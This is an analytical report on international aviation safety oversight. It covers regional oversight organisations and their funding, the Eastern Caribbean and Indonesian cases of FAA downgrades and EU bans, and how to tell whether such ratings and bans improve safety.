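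The European Union funds a separate project to improve African oversight, which EASA carries out mainly through regional organisations. The European Commission also asks individual EU governments to help, and it gave particular attention to Kyrgyzstan before lifting the ban on that country's airlines. American help usually goes directly to one country, as it did to Mexico after the 2021 downgrade.

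Airlines also have an interest in better oversight, because they share airports and airspace with badly supervised operators. IATA runs the Collaborative Aviation Safety Improvement Program (CASIP) as part of its Focus Africa initiative. When it announced the 2024 safety figures, IATA said that CASIP "continues to mobilize resources" for key safety challenges, but this statement doesn't show whether any authority or airline became safer.

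Konzali, Foillard and Zizi (2025) wrote the most thorough recent study of African regional organisations, *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan*, a draft report from the French consultancy France Aviation Civile Services for the EU-funded project. They found that donors mainly pay for workshops, training and tools, not the organisations' running costs. National authorities could easily face the same problem. A donor could pay for every course the invented country's recruits need, but the country would still have to pay about 12 salaries a year after the project ended.

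Help can also overlap, because an African state may ask its regional organisation, ICAO's regional office, the African Civil Aviation Commission and foreign sponsors for assistance without coordinating the requests. Konzali and colleagues point out that the visiting experts may not know the latest regional rules. Donors can tell each other what they are doing through ICAO's online partnership tool, and the European Commission has encouraged its use.

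Assistance that leads to a rating or the end of a ban has an advantage over general training because the government knows what it will gain by acting on the advice. This may be why Nigeria, which belongs to a regional organisation, also asked the FAA for specialised help before its reassessment. But such assistance favours countries whose airlines want to fly to America or Europe, and these are not necessarily the countries with the most dangerous aviation.

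### Regional bodies and their powers

A regional safety oversight organisation can advise its members, give them technical assistance, or carry out oversight on their behalf. In its manual on these organisations, ICAO generally favours formal legal agreements, because they commit the members more firmly and make it easier to delegate work.

ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025) uses three levels, which roughly match advice, assistance and oversight on members' behalf. The organisations report their own levels, and some of the information dates from 2021. The Eastern Caribbean authority isn't on ICAO's list, so its row in the table is based on other sources.

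| Organisation | Members | Main sources of money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASSOA, East Africa | 8, including Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda | Member states, foreign funding | Level 1 |
| BAGASOO, West Africa | 7, including Ghana and Nigeria | Member states, fees, foreign funding, sales of software and training | Levels 1 and 2 |
| ACSA, Central America | 6, including Belize and Costa Rica | COCESNA, the region's air navigation company, and member states | Level 2 |
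| PASO, the Pacific | 10, including Papua New Guinea and Samoa | Member states, fees, foreign funding | Level 1 and some of Level 2 |
| Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) | 6, including Antigua and Barbuda | Member states | Acts as the members' civil aviation authority |

CASSOA mostly works on common rules. Its *Vision & Mission* describes its task as strengthening oversight by harmonising standards and practices. Members therefore don't each have to write their own regulations, and inspectors trained under the common rules can work more easily in other member states. Each national authority still certifies its own airlines.

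PASO comes closer to sharing inspectors. It provides specialised oversight services to the states that signed its treaty, according to its *Audits and Inspections*. Several of its members are small island countries that would struggle to keep a full set of specialists busy. BAGASOO and ACSA report giving both advice and practical assistance.

Members don't always use the services they pay for. Konzali and colleagues found that many African states welcome regional training but treat their organisation as a "service centre" from which they can pick what they like. They may help write common regulations but not adopt them at home. Some only occasionally invite regional staff to join national inspections. An inspector can't simply start work in a neighbouring country that has different rules.

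Differences in size also divide members. Nigeria's aviation industry is far larger than that of most other BAGASOO states, and South Africa similarly dominates SASO, the southern African organisation. The smaller members need help with basic tasks, while the larger ones have other ambitions. If the larger members lose interest, the organisation loses much of its expertise.

### Unpaid contributions and awkward sponsors

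A speaker at a 2017 forum, whose remarks ICAO recorded, warned that setting up a regional organisation doesn't guarantee effective oversight. Most of these organisations had trouble finding steady funding, which made it hard to get qualified staff. Konzali and colleagues describe a similar problem eight years later. SASO, for example, had only one expert in most of the subjects it covered, so a single resignation could stop its work in a subject.

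ASSA-AC, the organisation for six central African states, received less money than it was promised. Each member was supposed to contribute €100,000, but only two paid, and the regional economic community provided only half of its promised subsidy. The region's governments set up ASSA-AC as a specialised institution in 2012, but it was still recruiting inspectors and a technical director in preparation for becoming operational in early 2025.

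A small charge on passengers would be more reliable than contributions from finance ministries. In 2018, eight West African states approved a charge of 260 CFA francs, about €0.40, per international passenger to fund their planned joint agency. By early 2025 they had not issued the rules needed to collect it, and the agency was not yet operating, although an interim unit was doing some of its work.

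The amounts are modest. If the invented country's 12 inspectors and trainees cost an assumed €40,000 each per year, a charge of €0.40 on each of 1.2 million passengers a year would cover them. Revenue would fall in a slump such as the one in 2020, so the authority would need reserves. The government would also have to stop other ministries from taking the money.

Funding from the industry can create a conflict of interest. AAMAC, another African organisation, inspects the air navigation provider ASECNA on behalf of AAMAC's member states. According to Konzali and colleagues, most of AAMAC's money comes through ASECNA, from payments that ASECNA owes to those states. Central America's ACSA has a similar weakness. Its work includes air navigation, but it is a branch of the air navigation company COCESNA and is partly funded by COCESNA's income. These arrangements provide steadier funding than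 voluntary contributions, but ideally the inspected company would have no control over the inspector's budget.

### Why the Eastern Caribbean lost its rating

The Eastern Caribbean authority should be one of the strongest examples of sharing. In a legal study, Ratajczyk found that its members had delegated almost all of their safety functions to it, making it their single civil aviation authority in practice and in law. It had also earned a Category 1 rating by 2006, after each member state passed matching legislation and the authority recertified the regional airline LIAT (Searchlight, 2006).

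The FAA reviewed the authority in 2019 and made 14 recommendations, many of them administrative. The authority carried out 11 of them quickly, according to the *Communiqué* (2020) of the OECS, the regional organisation to which the six states belong. The other three required every member state to change its laws, and the work was unfinished when the FAA reassessed the region. The FAA (2020) announced the downgrade to Category 2 on 8 May 2020.

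All six states had to issue safety oversight regulations and pass legislation on Article 83 *bis*, which lets countries transfer responsibility for leased aircraft. They also had to give the authority's director general the power to issue and revise operating regulations. The last reform may be the most important, because without it the authority has inspectors for the whole region but needs national governments to update the rules its inspectors enforce.

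Even with pooling, each of the six states must still pass its own laws. Because they receive a single rating, one slow parliament can hold back the other five. If each state had an 80 per cent chance of passing a law on time, independently of the others, the chance of all six doing so would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A regional authority therefore works best if its members let it issue binding technical rules directly, as some central and west African states have done through their economic communities.

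The heads of government said in 2020 that the outstanding matters were regulatory and did not call into question the safety of the region's airlines and airports. That fairly describes the three missing laws, but members were also behind with their contributions to the authority. At the same meeting, they agreed to pay their arrears and considered adopting Antigua and Barbuda's method of setting aside airport or other fees for the authority. ICAO's assistance programme for the region, which Canada, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States support, aims to resolve significant safety concerns and regain Category 1.

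Progress has been slow. In March 2025, Antigua.news' *ECCA on Track to Regain Category One Status* reported that regaining Category 1 still depended on legislation in the member states, and the FAA still listed the region in Category 2 that April. About five years after the downgrade, the authority's director general said it had completed all the major regulatory reforms and was ready for a visit from the FAA's technical team (ABS TV Radio, *ECCAA Reports Progress in Efforts to Regain Category One Aviation Status*). By then the authority and the FAA were meeting monthly, though a US government shutdown had forced them to reschedule some meetings (Antigua News Room, *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing*).

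The downgrade doesn't prove that these islands would have done better with six separate authorities. Suriname has its own authority, and the FAA rated it Category 1 on its April 2025 list, higher than the shared authority. Less than seven weeks later, the EU banned all of Suriname's airlines, but it has not banned those of the Eastern Caribbean.

### Tanzania, banned despite a shared body

Tanzania had belonged to CASSOA for years when the EU banned all Tanzanian airlines. It also belongs to SASO, but Konzali and colleagues describe it as fully committed to CASSOA and essentially active only there. Tanzania therefore probably did not fail for lack of involvement.

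A better explanation is that CASSOA had no power over the tasks that Tanzania did badly. It could offer common rules and advice, but the Tanzanian authority decided how many inspectors to employ, how thoroughly to examine an airline and whether to issue a certificate. Kenya and Rwanda belong to the same organisation but have Category 1 ratings from the FAA, which suggests that national authorities still matter much more than the regional one.

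ICAO assessed CASSOA in October 2024 on general criteria and airworthiness. Two months later, a European team found problems in how Tanzania issued certificates of airworthiness. Both findings can be right because ICAO assessed the regional organisation, while the Europeans visited a national authority. But an official in London could learn little about an aircraft from Dar es Salaam from a good assessment of CASSOA.

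Costa Rica was similarly a member of Central America's ACSA when it failed its FAA reassessment in 2018. The official should therefore ask who signed the airline's certificate and who last inspected it. If a regional inspector did the work, the official should also ask whether the national authority acted on the findings.

Membership of a regional organisation is almost useless on its own as a sign of good or bad oversight, because banned countries are about as likely to be members as other countries. Of the 16 countries under EU country-wide bans after June 2026, 14 appear on ICAO's list as members of at least one regional organisation. The list includes about 160 member states and territories in total, among them nearly all of Europe.

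### Do authorities improve because of the help?

During years of assistance, Africa's two ICAO regions improved their scores for resolving safety issues more than any other region did. Konzali and colleagues attribute some of Africa's overall improvement to the regional organisations, but they also credit the AFI Plan and many other initiatives, and nobody has separated the effects of each.

The same score fell in the ICAO region that includes ACSA and the Eastern Caribbean authority. These regional averages do not show whether shared oversight helped Africa or harmed the Caribbean, because they also include countries outside these organisations, and because governments changed their laws, budgets and staff for reasons unrelated to regional help.

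None of these before-and-after scores has a proper comparison group of similar authorities that received no help in the same period. Such a group would be hard to find now that most countries belong to a regional organisation and many receive several kinds of assistance. Donors also tend to choose countries with low scores, some of which would have risen at the next audit anyway, because a very low result is often partly due to a bad year or missing paperwork.

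Regional organisations also regularly help their members prepare for ICAO's audits, so a higher score may show only that a country has learned to present its evidence better. Some members have no earlier score to compare with. Five of the six states that ICAO had never audited by the end of 2024 belong to CASSOA, PASO or the Eastern Caribbean authority.

ICAO has begun to assess the regional organisations directly. The programme is voluntary, and the organisations pay the costs. ICAO ran pilot assessments of ACSA, BAGASOO and PASO before the pandemic, and CASSOA was the first to be assessed under the revised method. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) says that each assessment produces a score, meant to show how much confidence states can have in delegating work to the organisation, but it doesn't give any scores. CASSOA's feedback was positive, which is encouraging but not independent evidence.

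AAMAC is due for an assessment by the end of 2026, and PASO may have another in 2027. A second assessment would show whether PASO itself has improved since its pilot, but not whether its members supervise airlines better. To find that out, donors could start the same programme in similar countries at different times and compare those already receiving help with those still waiting. They could count completed inspections, serious faults still open after six months, and trained inspectors who remain three years later. With so few countries, the comparison would miss small effects, but it could show whether the training leaves an authority with more working inspectors.

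## How Indonesia got its European and American restrictions lifted

Indonesia spent more than nine years in the FAA's Category 2 and almost eleven under an EU ban. During that time its government passed a new aviation law, Australia trained its inspectors and accident investigators, and ICAO's score for its aviation authority rose from very poor to well above the world average. Two Indonesian airliners have crashed since the restrictions ended, killing many people.

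### Fast growth and two crashes

Indonesia deregulated its domestic air market in 2000, and its independent airlines grew quickly. Australian Times reports that this growth came partly at the expense of safety. The FAA had last assessed the country's aviation authority, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, in September 1997, so the authority's Category 1 rating was based on a much smaller industry.

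The directorate is part of the Transportation Ministry, and the state also owns Garuda Indonesia, the national airline. Ionides and Learmount noted in *Flight International* that Garuda had persuaded the government in early 2005 to keep foreign low-cost airlines out of Jakarta, Bali, Medan and Surabaya. That decision was about competition, but an airline with so much influence can also be hard to regulate.

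On 1 January 2007, Adam Air flight 574, a Boeing 737, crashed into the sea off Sulawesi, killing all 102 people on board. The pilots had lost control while trying to deal with a navigation fault. On 7 March, another 737, Garuda flight 200, landed at Yogyakarta much too fast and ran off the end of the runway. The crash and fire killed 21 people, five of them Australians.

The government then reviewed its airlines, found that none met all the minimum safety standards, and threatened to close several of the worst. On 16 April the FAA downgraded Indonesia to Category 2. U.S. Embassy Jakarta attributed the decision to "serious concerns" about the directorate's safety oversight and operational control systems. ICAO's audit that year found 121 deficiencies, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesian airlines can fly to US as FAA upgrades safety rating* (2016).

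The downgrade had little immediate effect because no airline flew non-stop between the two countries. The EU ban, imposed in July, was potentially more costly. It covered all 51 Indonesian airlines, and AINonline (2018) reports that travel agents in Europe also had to tell customers planning to travel within Indonesia about the country's poor safety record. Even an airline that did not plan to fly to Europe could lose European tourists on its domestic flights.

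### Inspectors, a new law and Australian money

The ministry first dealt with inspectors who were too close to the airlines. Its inspector general said he had recalled all 100 principal maintenance and operations inspectors from the field to reduce conflicts of interest, according to a leaked cable from U.S. Embassy Jakarta (2007). The ministry also drew up a plan for stricter sanctions and airline fares that reflected the cost of safety, but the embassy found that the plan lacked detail.

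Recalling existing inspectors did not increase the total number, which Anthony Albanese, then Australia's transport minister, put at just 116 for more than 230 million people. That was a little over two for each of the 51 banned airlines. The government reduced the workload slightly in 2008 by withdrawing Adam Air's air operator certificate.

The legal reform came with Aviation Act No. 1 of 2009. In a paper submitted to ICAO (2018), Indonesia said the act allowed for safety management in line with ICAO's programme, and that the government had since required the industry to adopt safety management systems.

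Australia began its aid programme, the Indonesia Transport Safety Assistance Package, after the Garuda crash. It originally planned to give A$10 million of aviation aid, according to the embassy cable. The programme received about A$43 million between 2007 and 2015, but this also paid for work on sea and land transport. The *Review of the Indonesia Transport Safety Assistance Package (ITSAP) 2014/15* (2015), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), counted 97 projects and more than 10,000 trained officers.

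The numbers were much smaller for airline inspectors, at least at first. The first group had six people, who spent two weeks in a Brisbane classroom and two weeks getting practical experience. Each had a mentor to follow their progress after they returned to Jakarta, where they were supposed to pass on their skills.

Australia also trained Indonesia's accident investigators, who work for the National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT). DFAT's review credited the programme with helping them investigate the 2014 AirAsia crash. The training seems to have been one of the programme's more lasting results. The KNKT published final reports on all six accidents discussed here, whereas IATA found final reports for only about a fifth of recent African accidents.

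The review found that improvements lasted better in agencies with operational duties, such as air traffic control, than in those responsible for policy and regulation, particularly in land transport. It also found that the programme's managers had mainly monitored spending and activities instead of outcomes. The figure of 10,000 trained officers is therefore weak evidence that the directorate supervised airlines any better.

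### Early exemptions and a bad audit

The EU began exempting individual airlines from its ban before the whole authority had improved. In July 2009 it exempted Garuda, Airfast, Mandala and Ekspres Transportasi Antarbenua. It added Indonesia AirAsia a year later, according to Aviation Safety Network, and then Lion Air and Garuda's low-cost subsidiary Citilink. This treated the better airlines more fairly than most country-wide bans do today.

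But the exemptions may also have weakened the pressure on the government. Garuda had the most to gain from access to Europe, and it was free to fly there after only two years. Most of the airlines still under the ban had no aircraft that could reach Europe, so they had less reason to lobby for a stronger authority.

In May 2014, nearly five years after the first exemptions, ICAO audited Indonesia again and gave it an effective implementation score of 45.33 per cent, against a world average of 62.5 that year. Widhiarto (2015), in *Local airlines struggling to meet safety standards*, reported that Indonesia was below average in all eight audit areas. Its worst result was for the organisation of the authority, where the world average was 64 per cent. Indonesia scored 17.6 per cent, or 20 per cent according to Airwise's *Indonesian Air Safety Hurt By Inadequate Staff*.

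The main reason was again a shortage of staff. AviTrader reported that Indonesia could not find and train enough people to keep up with the industry's growth. By then the Australian programme had been running for seven years.

It isn't clear whether the authority had deteriorated since 2007 or just failed to keep up. Converting the count of 121 deficiencies into a percentage would require knowing how many questions the auditors asked.

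### Category 1 and the end of the EU ban

The ministry soon claimed to have solved most of the problems. In The Nation's *Indonesia to boost aviation standards*, its director for air transportation said the corrective actions were 96.2 per cent complete and that the ministry's own analysis put Indonesia's score "well above 60". ICAO had not yet checked this. In February 2016 Antara, the Indonesian news agency, reported that the official score was still 45.

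The FAA lifted its restrictions first, restoring Indonesia's Category 1 rating on 15 August 2016. It had given the directorate technical support and begun a new audit in early 2015. An Indonesian official, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Indonesian airlines green light for US flights*, said the effort had taken ten years and outlasted four ministers and four directors general. India regained the same rating in 15 months and Mexico in 28.

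Indonesia passed the FAA's assessment six months after its ICAO score was 45 per cent. The two results are compatible, because the ICAO score still reflected the 2014 audit and covered airports, air navigation and accident investigation, which the FAA doesn't assess. But the FAA does require enough qualified inspectors, so either Indonesia had fixed its most serious weakness, the shortage of inspectors, within about two years, or the FAA accepted less than ICAO wanted.

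ICAO's next on-site check, in October 2017, supports the first explanation. It raised Indonesia's score to 80.34 per cent, according to Industry.co.id's *Achieve ICAO Award, RI Flight Safety Is Racing*, although an article on ICAO's news site gives 80.14. For a country with 700 applicable questions, a rise of 35 points would mean ICAO accepted about 245 more answers. Among countries whose scores rose between audits, the average gain was 21 points.

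The score may have jumped so much partly because of the type of visit. Industry.co.id calls it an audit, but the ICAO article attributes the score to a validation mission. Such a mission provides good evidence that a state has corrected its earlier faults, but weaker evidence that no new ones have appeared, because finding new faults is not its main purpose.

The European Union then sent its own team in March 2018, according to Crisis24's *EU lifts ban on all Indonesian airlines* (2018). The Air Safety Committee unanimously supported lifting the ban at the end of May, and the Commission cleared all the remaining airlines on 14 June. The clearance had little effect on flights. According to TravelMole's *All Indonesian airlines removed from EU banned list* (2018), the airlines with the money and aircraft for long flights were already off the banned list, and only Garuda was flying to the EU.

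No Indonesian airline was on the EU list after its June 2026 update. The ICAO score was confirmed less recently. In May 2025 the directorate held a five-day workshop with French help to prepare for its next audit, according to Antara's *Transportation ministry ensures readiness for aviation safety audits*. By then more than seven years had passed since the 2017 visit, a long time for an authority that had already fallen behind its industry once.

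### Accidents during and after the restrictions

The table compares six major accidents with the EU's treatment of each airline at the time. It isn't a complete list of Indonesian accidents.

| Date | Flight | Aircraft | Deaths | EU status of the airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2007 | Adam Air 574 | Boeing 737-400 | 102 | Not yet banned |
| 7 March 2007 | Garuda 200 | Boeing 737-400 | 21 | Not yet banned |
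| 28 December 2014 | Indonesia AirAsia 8501 | Airbus A320 | 162 | Exempted since 2010 |
| 16 August 2015 | Trigana Air 267 | ATR 42 | 54 | Banned |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Boeing 737 MAX 8 | 189 | Cleared |
| 9 January 2021 | Sriwijaya Air 182 | Boeing 737-500 | 62 | Cleared |

Three of the last four crashes involved airlines that the EU had exempted or cleared, so an exemption did not guarantee safety. The EU may still have been right to admit these airlines, because a well-run airline can have an accident, and the larger airlines made far more flights than the small ones still under the ban.

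The KNKT's reports help separate the causes. On AirAsia 8501, a cracked solder joint repeatedly set off a rudder warning. The same system had failed 23 times in the previous year, and the airline had not found a lasting fix. When the crew cut power to a flight computer to try to clear the warning, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. They had not practised recovering from such an upset in an A320. A competent authority should notice that an airline keeps resetting the same fault and that its pilot training has a gap.

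Trigana flight 267 hit a mountain in Papua after its crew left the prescribed approach in cloudy weather. Investigators learned that some of the airline's pilots habitually switched off the terrain warning system, and that the company had not managed to stop them. Papua's mountains and shortage of navigation aids make flying there harder, whichever authority oversees it. But letting pilots disable the warning system is a failure of management, and also of oversight if inspectors could have found out about it.

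Lion Air 610 is different because the most important fault was in the aircraft's design. The 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals. The FAA had certified the design, and Indonesia, like other countries, accepted the certification. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same system activated. The two airlines had different regulators, so the design fault can't be blamed on Indonesian oversight.

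Indonesia still bore part of the responsibility. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had struggled with the same problem but left important details out of their report, and Lion Air's mechanics sent the aircraft out again without fixing it. An American repair company had miscalibrated the sensor, and the investigators found no proof that Lion Air had tested it properly after fitting it. Better oversight might have kept this aircraft on the ground, but the other 737 MAXs would still have been dangerous.

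The Sriwijaya aircraft was an older type of 737 without MCAS. Its autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, reduced power on only one side, and the pilots didn't notice in time that the aircraft was rolling. The airline had failed to fix earlier faults in the same system. Four of the six aircraft, those of Adam Air, AirAsia, Lion Air and Sriwijaya, crashed after a fault had come back repeatedly. Most worryingly, this pattern continued after Indonesia's ICAO score had almost doubled.

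Accident figures are too sparse to show a trend. DFAT's review gives seven serious accidents and incidents in 2011, three in 2012, seven in 2013 and five in 2014. These counts aren't adjusted for traffic, and they seem to cover all flights in Indonesia, regardless of the operator. The 56 deaths in 2012 probably include 45 on a demonstration flight of a Russian Sukhoi airliner.

In the years after the ban, from 2018 to 2022, the death risk on Indonesian domestic flights was roughly 1 in 1.6 million per boarding, at least. Barnett's least safe group of countries averaged about 1 in 2.2 million in the same years. The Indonesian estimate counts about 230 passengers killed in the Lion Air and Sriwijaya crashes and assumes 76 million domestic passengers every year, the 2019 total in *Scheduled flights* (Adventy and Anggela, 2025). That assumption is generous because of the pandemic, and even in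 2024 there were only 63.7 million.

Without the Lion Air crash, the same calculation gives about 1 in 7.6 million. Any judgment of Indonesia's safety after its recovery therefore depends heavily on how one treats a single accident, caused mainly by an American design. Even 1 in 7.6 million isn't enough to conclude that the reforms made flying safer, since one more crash like Sriwijaya's would change it to about 1 in 3.8 million.

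### Why the authority improved

The usual explanation for how bans work is that airlines fear losing routes. This fits the first two years best, when Garuda wanted to fly to Europe and was among the first airlines the EU exempted. The explanation fits the later improvement less well, because Garuda already had access to Europe when the authority scored 45 per cent in 2014. The American market still offered an incentive, as Garuda hoped to start flights to Los Angeles and New York in 2017, but these were new routes and no existing service was at risk.

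National pride may have mattered more than the routes. In February 2016 Indonesia was campaigning for a seat on the ICAO Council after four failed attempts, and Antara's report discussed the campaign together with the poor score. A country that wants to help govern world aviation has good reason to be embarrassed by scoring below average in every area. ICAO's president later presented Indonesia with a certificate for its progress in 2017. The seat was for 2016 to 2019, so the higher score came too late to help win that election. Pride could explain why Indonesia started the work, but the country must have had another reason to continue.

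Domestic politics probably both slowed and helped the recovery. Four changes of minister in ten years would make it hard to carry out a long recruitment plan. But the AirAsia crash came only seven months after the bad audit, and together they gave the government a strong reason to act. The FAA's upgrade and the higher ICAO score both followed within three years, which fits this explanation but fits the campaign for the Council seat almost as well.

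Aid alone does not explain the sudden rise well. Australia had spent or committed more than A$38 million by mid-2014, when the score was still very low, and the funding covered by DFAT's review ended in June 2015. Training can take years to have an effect, so some of the later gains may have come from earlier courses. Most plausibly, aid gave Indonesia people who knew what to do, and the audit, the crash and the prospect of an upgrade led the government to let them do it.

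Australia's aid was partly self-interested. *Implementasi Aviation Safety Improvement oleh Pemerintah Indonesia-Australia melalui Kerjasama Air Transport Sector*, an Indonesian academic article, describes the cooperation as a political negotiation in which both countries pursued their national interests. Many Australians fly in Indonesia, so their government had reason to keep paying even when progress was slow. A country with fewer foreign visitors might not find a donor so willing to wait.

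New aircraft can't explain the ICAO score, which measures the authority, not the fleet. They may have reduced accidents by replacing worn-out equipment, but the two deadliest crashes in the table involved an AirAsia A320 that was about six years old and a Lion Air 737 MAX that had been in service for less than three months.

### Why Indonesia is missing from the FAA's list

Indonesia is in neither category on the FAA list of 18 April 2025. The FAA very probably removed it for inactivity, as it did Nigeria, although the list does not include reasons. Indonesia was not downgraded a second time, because a failing country would be in Category 2.

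It is less certain which version of the inactivity rule applied. Under the FAA's four-year rule of 2013, any codeshare with an American airline counts as activity, and Garuda had one with Delta. According to Antara's *Delta Air Lines and Garuda Indonesia to launch codeshare service* (2014), it put Garuda's code on Delta's flights from Tokyo to Los Angeles and Seattle. If the codeshare was still running, it could have kept Indonesia on the list.

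The codeshare with Delta would not have helped under the two-year rule in the Federal Register (2022), because Delta was operating the flights itself. The rule counted codeshares only when an American airline put its code on a foreign airline's flights, since only then does the FAA need to know how well the foreign authority supervises that airline.

Under the 2022 policy, most ordinary contact between authorities also did not keep a rating current. RRI's *Indonesia Positions Itself as Regional Hub for Aviation Safety Training* describes a 15-day course for airworthiness inspectors that an Indonesian training centre ran with ICAO, the FAA and Boeing. Training of this kind counted only if it was technical assistance for identified failings. The 2022 rule therefore fits Indonesia's case better, as it does Nigeria's, but the older rule could also have applied if the Delta arrangement had ended.

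Under the 2013 rule, the FAA must formally notify a country's authority before removing it, and must also tell the public. A dated notice should easily settle the question by showing which rule was in force at the time.

Garuda could not revive its plans for Los Angeles or New York with its own aircraft until the FAA had reassessed the directorate.

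## Judging whether ratings and bans make flying safer

Indonesia's aviation authority improved while the country was under American and European restrictions, but one case isn't enough to tell how much the restrictions helped. Estimating that would require a comparison with similar countries that faced no restrictions. Whether a rating or ban works also depends on its purpose. It might protect passengers at the destination, push the restricted country to reform, deter other countries from neglecting their oversight, or inform travellers, and it could do one of these well without doing the others.

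| Possible effect | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting passengers at the destination | Fewer deaths on flights there than without the ban | No estimate found |
| Reform in the listed country | ICAO scores or accident rates improve more than in similar unlisted countries | Interviews and case studies, but no controlled study found |
| Deterrence elsewhere | Authorities with valuable routes to lose improve more than equally weak ones without them | Officials' accounts, but no controlled study found |
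| Informing travellers | Bookings on an airline fall after its listing | An opinion survey, but no study of bookings found |

"None found" here means that a limited search found no such studies, so some may exist. Most of the available evidence comes from the governments that run the lists and the airlines that lose money because of them.

### Protection at the destination

An EU ban stops an airline from flying its own aircraft to Europe. The number of deaths this prevents depends on how dangerous the airline is and how often it would have flown there. An airline making 1,000 flights a year to Europe would have the equivalent of one crash without survivors about every 550 years if its fatality risk matched the 2021–25 average for African airlines, 1.83 per million flights. Twenty such airlines, each ten times as dangerous, would together have one about every three years. Accident statistics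 might therefore not show the effect of even a worthwhile ban.

The EU's list of banned airlines also adds less protection than it did before 2014, because foreign airlines would now need EASA's authorisation even without it. Only the list, however, covers flights that cross EU airspace without landing. The FAA's Category 2 rating gives weaker protection than an EU ban because airlines from the rated country can continue their existing US flights.

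### Reform in listed countries

The fullest assessment is the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019), which covers the list from 2006 to 2017. It reports a consensus among those consulted that the list had helped to improve safety standards abroad. Consultants carried out 44 interviews and collected 103 usable survey responses, but 71 of these came from EU bodies or member states' authorities, which run the list. The consultants also studied Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia in depth, but the Commission had already removed all three from the list, so the case studies were skewed towards countries that had improved.

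The Kazakh case is still useful because people involved, who were well placed to know, said the ban had made air safety a political priority for several years. But several countries banned in 2006 were still banned when the evaluation came out, and it studied none of them in the same depth.

According to the evaluation, the number of fully banned countries rose until 2009 and then began to fall because of successful reforms. The fall did not last, as the number was 15 in November 2009 (Werfelman, 2010, *Checking the List*) and 16 in both April 2019 and June 2026. Seven countries had left the list by mid-2018, but others had joined it.

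The evaluation's main numerical evidence is the SAFA ratio from ramp inspections. The average fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in February 2018. Some of this is probably real improvement, but banning the worst airlines lowers the average even if no airline improves, because inspectors in the EU no longer check their aircraft. For example, if 90 airlines have a ratio of 0.6, ten have a ratio of 3.0, and all are inspected equally often, the average is 0.84. It drops to 0.6 when the EU bans the ten. Four-fifths of the actual fall came in the list's first three years, which the removal of banned airlines and rapid reform explain about equally well.

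### Improvements that would have happened anyway

Countries often attract attention after a bad year, and the next year is usually better. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) describes the same pattern in runway incursions (the unauthorised presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway) at American airports. It warns that a quiet airport with three incursions in one year may be ordinary, and that part of the later decline is "regression to the mean", a return to the usual level.

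The effect can be large. If 100 equally safe countries each averaged one serious accident a year, about eight of them would have three or more in a typical year by chance. If a government then banned those eight, their average would fall from 3.3 accidents in the year before the ban to one in the year after, a drop of 70 per cent, even if the ban did nothing.

This bias is smaller for recent EU bans, because the Commission relies on audits and visits more than on accident counts. But Indonesia's ban followed two fatal crashes in just over two months, so some improvement was likely even without the ban.

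Researchers can reduce the problem by using a comparison group:

Effect of a ban = change in listed countries − change in similar unlisted countries

If listed countries' ICAO scores rose from 50 to 65 per cent while those of similar unlisted countries rose from 50 to 60, the ban's effect would be 5 percentage points, not the full 15. Similar countries are hard to find because the Commission considers whether an authority is willing to fix its problems, and so may ban the countries least likely to reform. Comparing listed with unlisted countries would then make bans look less effective than they are.

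Accidents are even harder to use as a measure than scores because there are so few of them. If a country had five fatal accidents in the ten years before a ban and two in the ten years after, the drop could be due to chance. Even if its expected number had stayed at five, it would have had about a one in eight chance of two or fewer.

Records can change with reform. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper about an international accident database, says that published reports are thinner where states lack the capacity to investigate. It also cites research on American commercial aviation in which accidents helped predict later voluntary safety reports. A reforming authority may therefore seem to have more incidents because it has started recording them.

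A country's accident rate can also fall because a dangerous airline closed or moved abroad. A closure makes flying safer, but a move may only shift the accidents to another country's statistics. A good study would therefore track aircraft and managers across borders.

A foreign ban does not directly protect passengers on a country's domestic flights. The country's overall accident rate could rise after its airlines lost their flights to Europe, because domestic flights, often on small turboprops, would make up a larger share of its flying. Studies should therefore measure accident rates for domestic and international flights separately.

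### Deterrence

The European Commission considers deterrence one of the list's main benefits. According to its evaluation, only a limited fraction of investigations ended in a ban, and authorities confronted with evidence often restricted an airline or withdrew its AOC themselves. The evaluation doesn't include the number of investigations or their outcomes. Some may have ended without a ban because the original suspicion was wrong.

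Less than four years after the list first appeared, the Commission called it "a success story from every angle" in a 2009 review quoted by Werfelman.

India's extra inspections before the FAA's 2026 visit are more direct evidence, but only of a short-term effect. A better test would compare weak authorities whose airlines earn a lot from flights to Europe with equally weak ones whose airlines fly only locally. If deterrence works, the first group should have improved more since 2006.

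The evaluation also says that some airlines with poor standards stay away from Europe to avoid an investigation. This protects people flying to Europe but not the airlines' passengers elsewhere.

### What Mexico's downgrade cost

The threat of a poor rating or a ban deters only if carrying it out would be costly, but the cost is hard to establish. *Mexico’s Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation* (Hanna, 2022) reported an IATA estimate that Mexican airlines would lose US$9.32 billion, or 65 per cent of their revenue. The head of Mexico's airline chamber told Skift that the loss was more than a billion dollars after two years. The headline figure in Aviación al Día (2022) was US$460 million.

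IATA's estimate is hard to believe. The airlines kept their domestic flights and existing flights to the United States, so the downgrade could hardly have cost them two-thirds of their revenue. The estimate may have included some effects of the pandemic. Mexico Business News' *Air Safety Rating Downgrade Less Damaging Than Expected* reported soon after the downgrade that the impact had been smaller than airline associations had warned.

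Changes in traffic are also hard to attribute to a rating alone. According to a study reported by Aviación al Día, US airlines had 86.4 per cent of scheduled international passenger traffic in part of 2021 and 71.5 per cent in the same part of 2022. Both shares were higher than in any year up to 2019, which the study attributed mainly to Mexico's downgrade to Category 2. But the US share fell by about 15 points while Mexico was still in Category 2, so something else, most likely the pandemic, must also have had a large effect.

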